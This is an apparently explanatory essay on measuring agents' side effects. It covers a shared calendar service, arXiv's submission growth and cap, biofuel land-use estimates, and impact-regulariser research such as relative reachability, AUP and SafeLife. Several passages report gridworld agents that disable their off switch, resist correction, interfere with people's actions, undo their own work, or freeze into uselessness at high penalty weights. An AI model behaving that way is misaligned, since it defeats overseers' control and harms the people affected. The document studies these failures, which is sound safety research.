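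The overloaded calendar service shows that the two can differ even when behaviour doesn't change. An attributional inventory would assign each of the 5,000 agents an equal share of the 40,000 failures a minute, or 8 each. To find the consequences of connecting the office agent, the developer compares the service with and without it. The agent sends 20 requests a minute, of which 12 get through and 8 fail. Without the agent, 12 more requests from other companies would get through each minute, so connecting it causes 12 failures a minute for those companies. If the service had only 2,000 agents, connecting the office agent would cause no failures.

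The answer also depends on who is deciding. Twelve failures spread over thousands of companies may not matter to the developer of one agent. But a vendor about to sell the same agent to another 1,000 companies would cause 20,000 more failures a minute, and should take that into account when rating the entry.

### How uncertain such estimates are

Later estimates for corn ethanol are mostly much lower than 104 grams. Taheripour and Tyner (2020) trace the decline in *US biofuel production and policy*. Hertel and colleagues arrived at 27 grams with a model that gave more weight to market responses, resource limits and yield improvements. Estimates from two widely used models fell to about 12 and 13 grams as researchers adjusted the models to what farmers had actually done. Taheripour and Tyner helped develop one of these models, so they are not neutral in the dispute.

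Other researchers still find larger effects. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, put the figure at 38.7 grams or more from land in the United States alone. A critique, *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, says this is considerably higher than other models suggest. It objects to the study's scenario without the biofuel policy, in which corn would have sold for less than it cost to grow in eight of eleven years.

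The choice of estimate can reverse the conclusion. If the ethanol's own emissions stay at their 2008 level of 74 grams, adding 12 gives 86, which is less than gasoline's 92. Adding 27 gives 101 and adding 38.7 gives about 113, both more than gasoline's.

The estimates depend heavily on assumptions that have little to do with ethanol. *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates* (Plevin, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that one of the strongest influences was how a model sorts land into categories and which categories it treats as unavailable for farming. For soybean biodiesel, Taheripour and Tyner tested the assumption about how easily buyers can switch to palm oil when soy oil becomes more expensive. Such switching may lead growers in Malaysia and Indonesia to plant more palms on carbon-rich peatland. Making it harder to switch in the model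 lowered the estimate from 17.5 grams to about 10.

Still, none of these estimates puts the effect at zero, as an inventory of the ethanol plant would. The office agent's developer doesn't even have a model of how customers respond to instant refunds. The developer could still record in an entry that claims may rise and give a rough range, such as 300 to 450 a month, which the accountant can later compare with the actual number.

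### arXiv's submissions and its cap

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check the submissions, and their time is limited in the same way as the calendar service's capacity. An agent that helps a mathematician write and post one paper uses up very little of it.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an arXiv announcement, reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled over the first eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

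According to Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. The cap was the latest in a series of reactions. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. These rules also affect researchers who never use AI.

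Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays (22). The cap may still have slowed the rise.

**How much of the growth comes from AI.** Contaldi (2026) separates two periods of arXiv's growth, using only the number of submissions and details such as their authors and fields. From January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers listed under computer science grew by 24% a year, while the number of all other papers grew by 8%, close to arXiv's long-term rate. The extra growth in those years came from more computer science research, especially on AI, and chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields.

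This changed after companies released models in late 2025 that could work for long periods with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its earlier trend. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers in mathematics were up 70% from the same months of 2025, compared with 33% for papers by several authors.

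Contaldi compared two closely related fields to test whether AI is the likely cause. Annual growth rose from 4.3% to 21.6% in theoretical particle physics, which people can do entirely at a desk, but fell from 13.8% to 10.6% in experimental particle physics. One survey fits this explanation less well, because it found that mathematicians had been the slowest to adopt a popular AI coding tool. Contaldi suggests that the effect depends on how well a model can do a field's central work, not on how many people use one product.

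This makes AI the most plausible cause of most of the recent excess, but the argument rests on timing and on the differences between fields. Contaldi acknowledges that an unrelated change in the more theoretical fields would look similar, though he knows of no such change. The figures also don't show which papers AI helped to write, or whether the additional papers are any good. An AI agent did the analysis and first draft for Contaldi's own paper in under four hours, work that he thinks would otherwise have taken at least a week.

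Evidence about individual authors is older and less secure. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that authors who began using language models posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv than similar authors who didn't. Their data end in June 2024, and they don't claim that language models caused the difference. They date an author's first use from the first abstract that looks machine-written. Contaldi reports a 2026 objection that such an abstract is more likely to appear in a month when the author posts many papers, and that the method therefore finds an increase even where language models have no effect.

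Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for papers written with it. Editors had been able to use the writing as a rough sign of quality, and that sign now misleads them. This harm is less obvious than the loss of moderators' time. No single author caused it, and an inventory of a writing assistant's interactions would be unlikely to include it.

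A cap on each person's papers has a limited effect when most of the growth comes from an increase in the number of authors. In mathematics, Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to that increase, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. Only 23.5% of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could have affected at most that share. These figures don't necessarily contradict Dietterich, who was talking about low-quality papers on the whole site.

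The cap also applies only to the author who submits a paper. Large collaborations will probably get around it by having different members submit, according to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026).

### Measuring and dividing the shared resource

The owner of a shared resource can measure how much of it is left, which an inventory entry can't show. The calendar provider can count all requests and publish the current load, and arXiv can record how long papers wait. The developer's entry then needs only the name of the resource, who measures it, and the level at which the agent has to slow down. For calendar searches, the entry could limit the agent to two a minute while the service is above 80% of capacity.

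The owner can also set a common budget and divide it among the agents. Suppose the provider keeps 10,000 of its 60,000 requests a minute for people who open their calendars by hand. The remaining 50,000 allow each of the 5,000 agents 10 requests a minute, half of what the office agent now uses. Equal shares are simple, but they leave capacity unused when some agents are idle. If only half of the agents are working, they can make just 25,000 requests a minute, though the service could answer twice as many. The provider could therefore let agents exceed their shares when the measured load is low.

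If each agent has its own limit, the total still grows with the number of agents. Suppose the company adds agents for stock and marketing and gives each the office agent's limit of 500 email recipients a day. The three could then use 1,500 of the company's 2,000, leaving 500 for the web shop. The gate should instead keep one count for all three and hold them to a common budget of 500. To prevent the marketing agent from using all of it, the company could guarantee each agent 100 recipients and let them share the other 200.

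arXiv's cap has the same weakness on a larger scale. In September, 13,536 people appeared as authors of mathematics papers. If each of them submitted two, arXiv would receive about 27,000 papers a month in mathematics alone, more than three times the actual number. A fixed total for the whole site would protect the moderators completely, but then arXiv would have to turn away good papers once it reached the limit.

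Whether the budget is set per agent or per customer also matters. If a provider allots requests to each agent, a company can double its share by running two agents. Allotting them to each paying customer is safer, because opening another account costs money. But a company with 140 staff then gets the same allotment as one with 14,000, unless the provider adjusts for size.

**Who sets the budget.** Within one company, a manager can decide between the shop and the support desk. When a resource has an outside owner, the owner usually decides and may consider only its own costs. Avasthi (2026) makes this objection to arXiv's cap. She argues that the cap is based on how much time volunteer moderators have, when the amount of research being done should determine how much gets published. Moderators can't check more papers than they have time for, but her point applies to any budget that treats today's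 capacity as fixed. The calendar provider, for example, could buy more servers, and the companies might prefer to pay for them.

Some shared resources, such as the world's crop prices and the trust that readers place in careful writing, have no owner. Some governments have tried to control indirect land-use change by adding an estimate of it to each fuel's emissions score. According to *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2017), doing this in a national fuel standard would reduce total emissions from 2007 to 2027 by only a further 1.3–2.6%.

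Governments can also decide not to count an effect. The US government gives clean fuels a tax credit based on their emissions. A 2025 law removed indirect land-use change from the calculation for fuels made after that year, and the Department of Energy revised its model to match in June, as KPMG's *DOE releases revised 45ZCF-GREET model* (2026) reports. This can lower a fuel's official score by as much as 20–25 grams per megajoule even if farmers clear the same amount of forest, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *H.R. 1 expands 45Z clean fuel production credit for conventional biofuels* (2025).

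## Penalising impact without a catalogue

A developer can't write a constraint for an effect that is missing from the inventory. In the late 2010s, several AI safety researchers tried to avoid this problem with an *impact regulariser*, a penalty that grows with a general measure of how much the agent changes the world. A robot that loses points for any large change might walk around a vase even if its designer never thought about vases.

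Most of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used simple simulated worlds.

### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step *t*:

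*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − λ *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *s*′ₜ₊₁)

*R* is the task reward, which depends on the state of the world *s*ₜ and the agent's action *a*ₜ. The action leads to the state *s*ₜ₊₁, and *d* measures how far this is from the *baseline* *s*′ₜ₊₁, the state the designer compares it with. The weight λ determines how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a given deviation. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight.

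Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. A ban on such changes would prevent an agent from making an omelette, for example, because it would have to break eggs. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a second by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

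### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise the agent also loses points for changes other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this *interference* with a sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, because nobody could restore the starting state afterwards.

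The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own work. In another example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so every further step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. So the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

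*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalised for each change once, when the change is made, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

With a starting-state baseline set on Monday morning, the office agent would lose points whenever a colleague rescheduled a meeting, and could win them back by restoring the old time. With an inaction baseline, it might collect its reward for moving a meeting to Tuesday and then move the meeting back. With a stepwise inaction baseline, it would have no reason to reverse either change.

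### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is to ask how easily the agent could get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, E is the expected value, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0.

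A penalty of 1 minus the reachability of the baseline has an obvious flaw. Any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* avoids this by counting how many other states the agent has made harder to reach:

*d*(*s*ₜ, *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0), summed over all states *s* in *S*

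*S* is the set of all possible states and |*S*| is their number. For each state, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from where the agent is now. It then averages these differences over all states, counting any gain in reachability as zero.

For example, suppose a robot stands to the left of a vase. It can cross to the right in one step by walking through the vase, or in two steps by going around. The robot is on the left or the right and the vase is intact or broken, which makes four states (ignoring the halfway point of the longer route). If the robot does nothing, it stays on the left with the vase intact. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

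| State | If the robot does nothing | After it breaks the vase | After it goes around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right, intact | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| **Average loss** | – | **0.45** | **0.07** |

The robot gets a small penalty even for going around the vase, because it would need two steps to get back. Breaking the vase makes both states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty for that is more than six times as high.

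### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth keeping within reach, and computing it means comparing all pairs of states. Turner and colleagues instead look at how well the agent could still pursue a set of *auxiliary* goals, which have nothing to do with its task. They call this *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It uses three formulas:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

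Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the *attainable value* of auxiliary goal *i*, which is the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the scale means the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

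The auxiliary goals can even be random. Turner and colleagues reason that actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others. Paint spilled in a factory hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify. An agent that protects its ability to pursue various arbitrary goals is therefore likely to protect what the designer cares about too.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one that depends on the robot's battery and one that depends on the vase. If the robot waits, their attainable values are 10 and 8, so the scale is 18. Treating each route as a single action gives these results:

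| Action | Task reward | Battery goal | Vase goal | Penalty | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, breaks the vase | 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 − λ × 6/18 |
| Long route | 4 | 9.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 − λ × 0.5/18 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight λ of 1, the short route scores 4.67 and the long route 3.97, so the robot breaks the vase. The long route scores higher once λ exceeds about 3.3. Above 144, the penalty for even the small drain on the battery exceeds the value of the task, and the robot waits forever.

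Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in attainable value as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to deter the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If a designer is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises all its attainable values. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

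### Comparisons in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent had to reach a goal square in four of them and rescue a vase from a belt in the fifth, the offsetting test. Each board tested for one mistake, and an agent that made it lost points in a score it couldn't see. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary goals.

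| Agent | Pushes a crate into a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off switch | Offsets its own work | Interferes with a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | No | No | No | No | No |
| AUP, starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, inaction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
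| Relative reachability, inaction | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Relative reachability did worse than the full version of AUP, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines and gains than about which measure is superior. On the crate board, as few as five random auxiliary goals prevented the side effect.

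Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines and several measures on the sushi belt, the vase belt and a board with a box that the agent could push into a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests when combined with the stepwise inaction baseline. The simple penalty for making the baseline unreachable failed the box test with every baseline, because moving the box in either direction was irreversible and so incurred the same penalty.

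Two features of this experiment limit what it shows. An agent without a penalty did well on both belts, so those boards could only reveal harm that the penalty itself caused. The researchers also tried eight weights for each penalty on each board and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who hasn't foreseen a side effect has no such score, so they can't choose the weight this way.

### SafeLife

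A gridworld with one obvious trap is much simpler than an office. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way.

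The agent earns points by building patterns in marked places or by removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and its side effect score measures how much it has disturbed them compared with what would have happened without it. Some levels also have *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 was a fair compromise between task performance and safety, though side effects remained considerable. With larger weights, the agents tended to do nothing. On levels with spawners, every new yellow cell added to the penalty, so the agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from producing more. This is another example of interference, and it occurred in an environment that nobody had designed to provoke it.

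In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that had no deliberate connection to green cells. A neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the reward for that goal. The agent first practised the auxiliary goal for a million steps to estimate its attainable values, then trained on its real task with the penalty.

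| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

On two of the levels without spawners, the simple starting-state penalty reduced side effects more than AUP did, but it also lowered task reward more. On levels with spawners, agents given the simple penalty usually earned no reward.

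These are the most encouraging results for impact regularisers, because nobody told the agent what the green cells were worth. But the agent still caused many side effects, and the main comparison used the same levels for training and testing. Turner and colleagues also couldn't explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight.

### When undoing is useful and waiting is harmful

Stepwise inaction prevents all offsetting, even when it is useful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is part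 of the baseline and the agent has no reason to prevent it. Similarly, the office agent would incur a penalty for removing a ticket from the queue when it opened the ticket, and would gain nothing by putting it back.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the inaction baseline, but replaced the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In a world without chance events, the credit for future task *i* is proportional to

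min(*V*ᵢ(*s*), *V*ᵢ(*s*′)),

where *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how well the agent could do the task from its current state and *V*ᵢ(*s*′) is how well it could have done it after waiting since the start. Saving the sushi earns nothing, because the sushi would have been gone if the agent had waited.

They also defined interference precisely. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when its only reward is for avoiding side effects, it can score higher than it would by following the baseline. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in worlds without chance events. Without the comparison to the baseline, the agent took the sushi in every game.

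Their exact method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that approximated it still caused 1.04 side effects per game on that board, compared with 3 for an agent without any such reward.

The inaction baseline brings back the harmful kind of offsetting, such as returning the rescued vase to the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) report in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that Krakovna and colleagues suggested preventing this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task's result lasts. Lindner and colleagues object that the reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. They propose a causal graph that separates the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave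 in place, from everything else, which it may undo. At the time, nobody had worked out how to do this for tasks without a definite goal.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car's driving system does nothing, the car will probably crash, so with stepwise inaction a crash is the baseline and the system is not penalised for causing one. If the office agent has copied half of the customer records to a new table and deleted the originals, stopping there is not a safe default either. The designer can specify a better baseline, such as "finish the copy", but has to know the task well.

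### Effects that come later

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, at the time of the stepwise inaction comparison. After that, the vase will break unless the agent acts, so the baseline includes the breakage.

Attainable values take future rewards into account, but they can still miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues show this with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 0.4%, so that staying on forever is worth 250. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it disables the switch immediately, the attainable value is 250. If it waits, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the attainable value is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would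 give 250. This is why a version of AUP without a model of its world failed the off-switch test.

The usual remedy is a *rollout*. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what happens if it acts now and then does nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent can't plan the landing of a jump if it must assume it will do nothing after taking off. The office agent would be penalised for leaving a customer unanswered whenever it opened a ticket, even if it was about to reply. It would be fairer to predict that the agent will carry on with its current plan, but that still requires a model of how customers and colleagues react.

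### Choosing the weight

In the worked example, any weight between 3.3 and 144 produced the right behaviour. Real tasks may allow a much narrower range. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the game, which reduced every attainable value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent's net reward was 1 − λ, and it never went to the goal when the weight λ was above 1. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

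Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight on the impact penalty and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may skip it and go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

The problem is worst where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. A robot that crosses a field changes next month's weather slightly, and so would almost anything else it might do. If the measure counts such changes, every action looks drastic. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight to let the robot move, the robot may also do real damage. Lindner and colleagues take up a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of particular outcomes. The robot's walk would hardly change the chance of rain next month, though it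 may change which days are wet. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact regulariser that used this idea.

### Good changes and large ones

A measure of how much the world changes doesn't show whether the change is good. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It chooses a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty solves this, since raising it only shuts the plant down. The system would also pass up a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, because that would be a change too.

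On the shared drive, such a measure could easily assign a higher impact to deleting a thousand obsolete logs than to losing one signed contract. AUP can distinguish the two if one of its auxiliary goals depends on the contract. But a designer who picks the goals for this reason has to know what matters on the drive, and the penalty was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method for limiting side effects must not prevent every large effect, because some are needed. For example, the company may need its office agent to warn 1,900 customers about a dangerous valve, which would be one of the largest effects the agent could have. Raising the reward for the task partly solves this. If both routes past the vase earned 10 points more, the robot would still prefer the long one once the weight exceeded 3.3, but it would keep working up to a weight of 504 instead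 of 144. However, the designer has to know in advance which tasks deserve a higher reward, and a very large reward can make serious side effects worth their penalty.

Schimpf and Fluri also object that these methods don't work from the start, because an agent has to learn its attainable values or reachabilities by exploring. If it explores the real world, nothing protects that world while it learns, and if it explores a simulation, what it learns may be wrong outside it. They add that relative reachability and the future-task method assume that the agent can observe the complete state of its world, while AUP might need less. They support these points with arguments, not experiments, but Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that an AUP agent can make serious mistakes during training.

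### Acting before the full objective is known

The early papers tested penalties without agreeing on what problem an ideal penalty would solve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proposed an answer. At first, the agent knows only how likely each possible objective is. The designer later reveals their full objective, which the agent pursues from then on. Until then, the agent should do reasonably well on average while keeping its options open. For example, a taxi driver without a passenger waits where many likely customers are nearby.

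Suppose the designer reveals the objective with probability *p* at each step. Turner and colleagues proved that the agent behaves optimally beforehand if it maximises the sum, over time, of

*R̄*(*s*) − (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*V̄*(*s*′) − *V̄*(*s*)),

with future steps discounted more heavily when *p* is high. *R̄*(*s*) is the average reward in state *s* over all the possible objectives. *V̄*(*s*) is the average of how well the agent could do on each of them from *s*, and *s*′ is where it would be if it had done nothing since the start. This is the general form of an impact regulariser, with a weight equal to the odds that the designer reveals the objective at a given step.

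This calculation for the vase example assumes that the two auxiliary goals are equally likely to be the full objective, treats the task rewards as average rewards, and covers only one step. The average attainable value is 6 after the short route, 8.75 after the long one and 9 after waiting. The long route is better than the short one when the weight exceeds 1/2.75, or about 0.36, which corresponds to a *p* of about 27%. Waiting is best only when *p* exceeds 94%. An agent that expects to hear the full objective soon should therefore give up more present reward to stay flexible.

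This result doesn't justify AUP as it stands. The term *V̄*(*s*′) is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The rest of the expression rewards the agent for being able to achieve many things, including things it couldn't achieve before, whereas AUP penalises such gains. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent with this reward might prevent people from correcting it. Their model leaves out this danger because the designer's message arrives whatever the agent does. They also acknowledge that the probabilities of the possible objectives are hard to specify.

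They tested AUP against this standard on the boards with the crate and the pacing person, revealing the objective after ten steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent outperformed an agent without a penalty in 78% of cases on the crate board, but in only 49% on the board with the person. They couldn't explain the difference. Random objectives are a demanding test, since many of them don't involve the crate or the person. When the objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP scored far higher on both boards.

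### Little testing on language-model agents

Researchers have hardly tried impact regularisers on agents that run on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is a partial exception. It replaces the auxiliary goals with ratings from smaller models, adjusts the weight as the agent works, and reports fewer ethical violations in text adventure games. In those games, each smaller model rated actions for a named concern such as honesty or harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about effects that nobody anticipated.

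The baseline is easier to define for the office agent than for a car, because doing nothing usually means not making the next call. The attainable values are much harder to estimate, because before each email the agent would need to predict how well it could still do several unrelated jobs after sending it. In SafeLife, an agent needed a million practice steps to learn such values for one auxiliary goal. The office agent can't send a million practice emails to real customers, and practising on a copy of the company's systems would give it no customer replies to learn from.

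## Using a catalogue and an impact penalty together

Researchers developed impact penalties partly to avoid listing every side effect, but most of their methods start from a list. That list may contain features of the world, permitted changes or goals, whereas an inventory contains an agent's interactions. Somebody still has to write the list and can leave things out.

The longest list is the one that Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose for very powerful AI systems. They would describe the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one possible set of values for all of these, the penalty is

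*R* = max |*P*(*V* | on) − *P*(*V* | off)|, over all possible *V*,

where "on" means that somebody switched the AI on and "off" means that nobody ever did. Armstrong and Levinstein think this would take millions if not billions of variables. No single one has to be important, because the idea is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The method wouldn't protect a company's files, though, since the loss of a signed contract has no noticeable effect on the Shanghai stock exchange.

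In another version, a large set of goals replaces the variables, and the AI has a low impact if switching it on makes little difference to any of them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a much shorter list of goals. Turner and colleagues assume that the designer supplies these auxiliary goals, and they treat relative reachability as a special case with one goal for every possible state. Random goals save the designer from choosing, but they can only reward differences that the agent's model represents. If the model doesn't record whether a file has another copy, no auxiliary goal can depend on that. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer still has to specify which tasks might matter later.

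### Listing the permitted changes

A designer can also list what may change and penalise everything else. Alexander Turner, lead author on the AUP papers, proposed this *whitelisting* in June 2018, according to LessWrong's *Impact Regularization*, an index of posts on the subject. The agent identifies the objects around it and loses points whenever one kind of object turns into another, unless that change is on the list. If the list only lets dirty plates become clean ones, the agent is penalised for turning a vase into shards, even if the designer never thought of vases.

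Turner tried this on 100 small random boards. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with a whitelist broke none as long as its sensors were reasonably accurate. If the designer forgets to permit something, the agent misses an opportunity but does no damage. Saltzer and Schroeder give the same reason for refusing access by default.

Turner acknowledged two weaknesses in the whitelist. Like the agent that took the sushi off the belt, the whitelisting agent has a reason to stop other people from making changes that aren't on the list. It can also ruin an object without changing what kind of object it is. If it erases a hard drive with a strong magnet, the drive is still a hard drive, so there is no penalty.

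### Asking about the features that matter

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the agent extend its list by asking the user. They sort the features of the agent's surroundings into *free* features, which it may change; *locked* features, which it must not change; and *unknown* features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

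In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. On other routes the robot moves a box, which may hold something fragile, or walks around the boxes and opens a door. It doesn't know which of these changes the user would mind, and asking about every object in the office would be tedious. It therefore works out which ones could make a difference:

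1. It plans as if all the unknown features were free. The best plan dirties the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so both of these are relevant too.
3. It locks other combinations of the relevant features, and stops when it has covered them all and no plan changes anything new.
4. It ignores the remaining features. One box and one door never come up in any plan, so the robot never asks about them.

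The robot may then ask a single question about at most *k* relevant features. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question.

For example, suppose a customer needs a video call with an engineer today. The office agent may ask the head of support about two bookings, and it has four plans:

- Move the staff meeting and take the demonstration room from the sales team, worth 10
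- Move the staff meeting and hold the call at a desk, worth 9
- Move the engineer's call with a supplier, worth 8
- Wait until tomorrow, which changes no booking, worth 2

| Bookings in the question | Worst case | Value the agent gets | Value with the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff meeting and room | Only the supplier call may change | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Room and supplier call | Only the meeting and the room may change | 2 | 10 | 8 |
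| Staff meeting and supplier call | Only the meeting and the room may change | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The agent should ask about the staff meeting and the supplier call, although its best plan also needs the room. Asking about the two bookings in that plan instead would leave it with nothing useful if the staff meeting can't move.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated offices, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the one an exhaustive search found, and needed much less computing time as the questions grew longer. A quicker method, which builds the question greedily from the most valuable plans, did about as well on short questions but worse on longer ones. When a question could cover nearly all the carpets, the choice hardly mattered.

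The first version assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and wants a better one. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers the case where every known plan changes something the robot doesn't know whether it may change. The robot then tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible on average.

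Both versions need an accurate model of the office. An "unknown" feature is one that somebody has put in the model without knowing whether the agent may change it. The questions therefore help when nobody has said whether the carpet matters, provided the carpet is already in the model.

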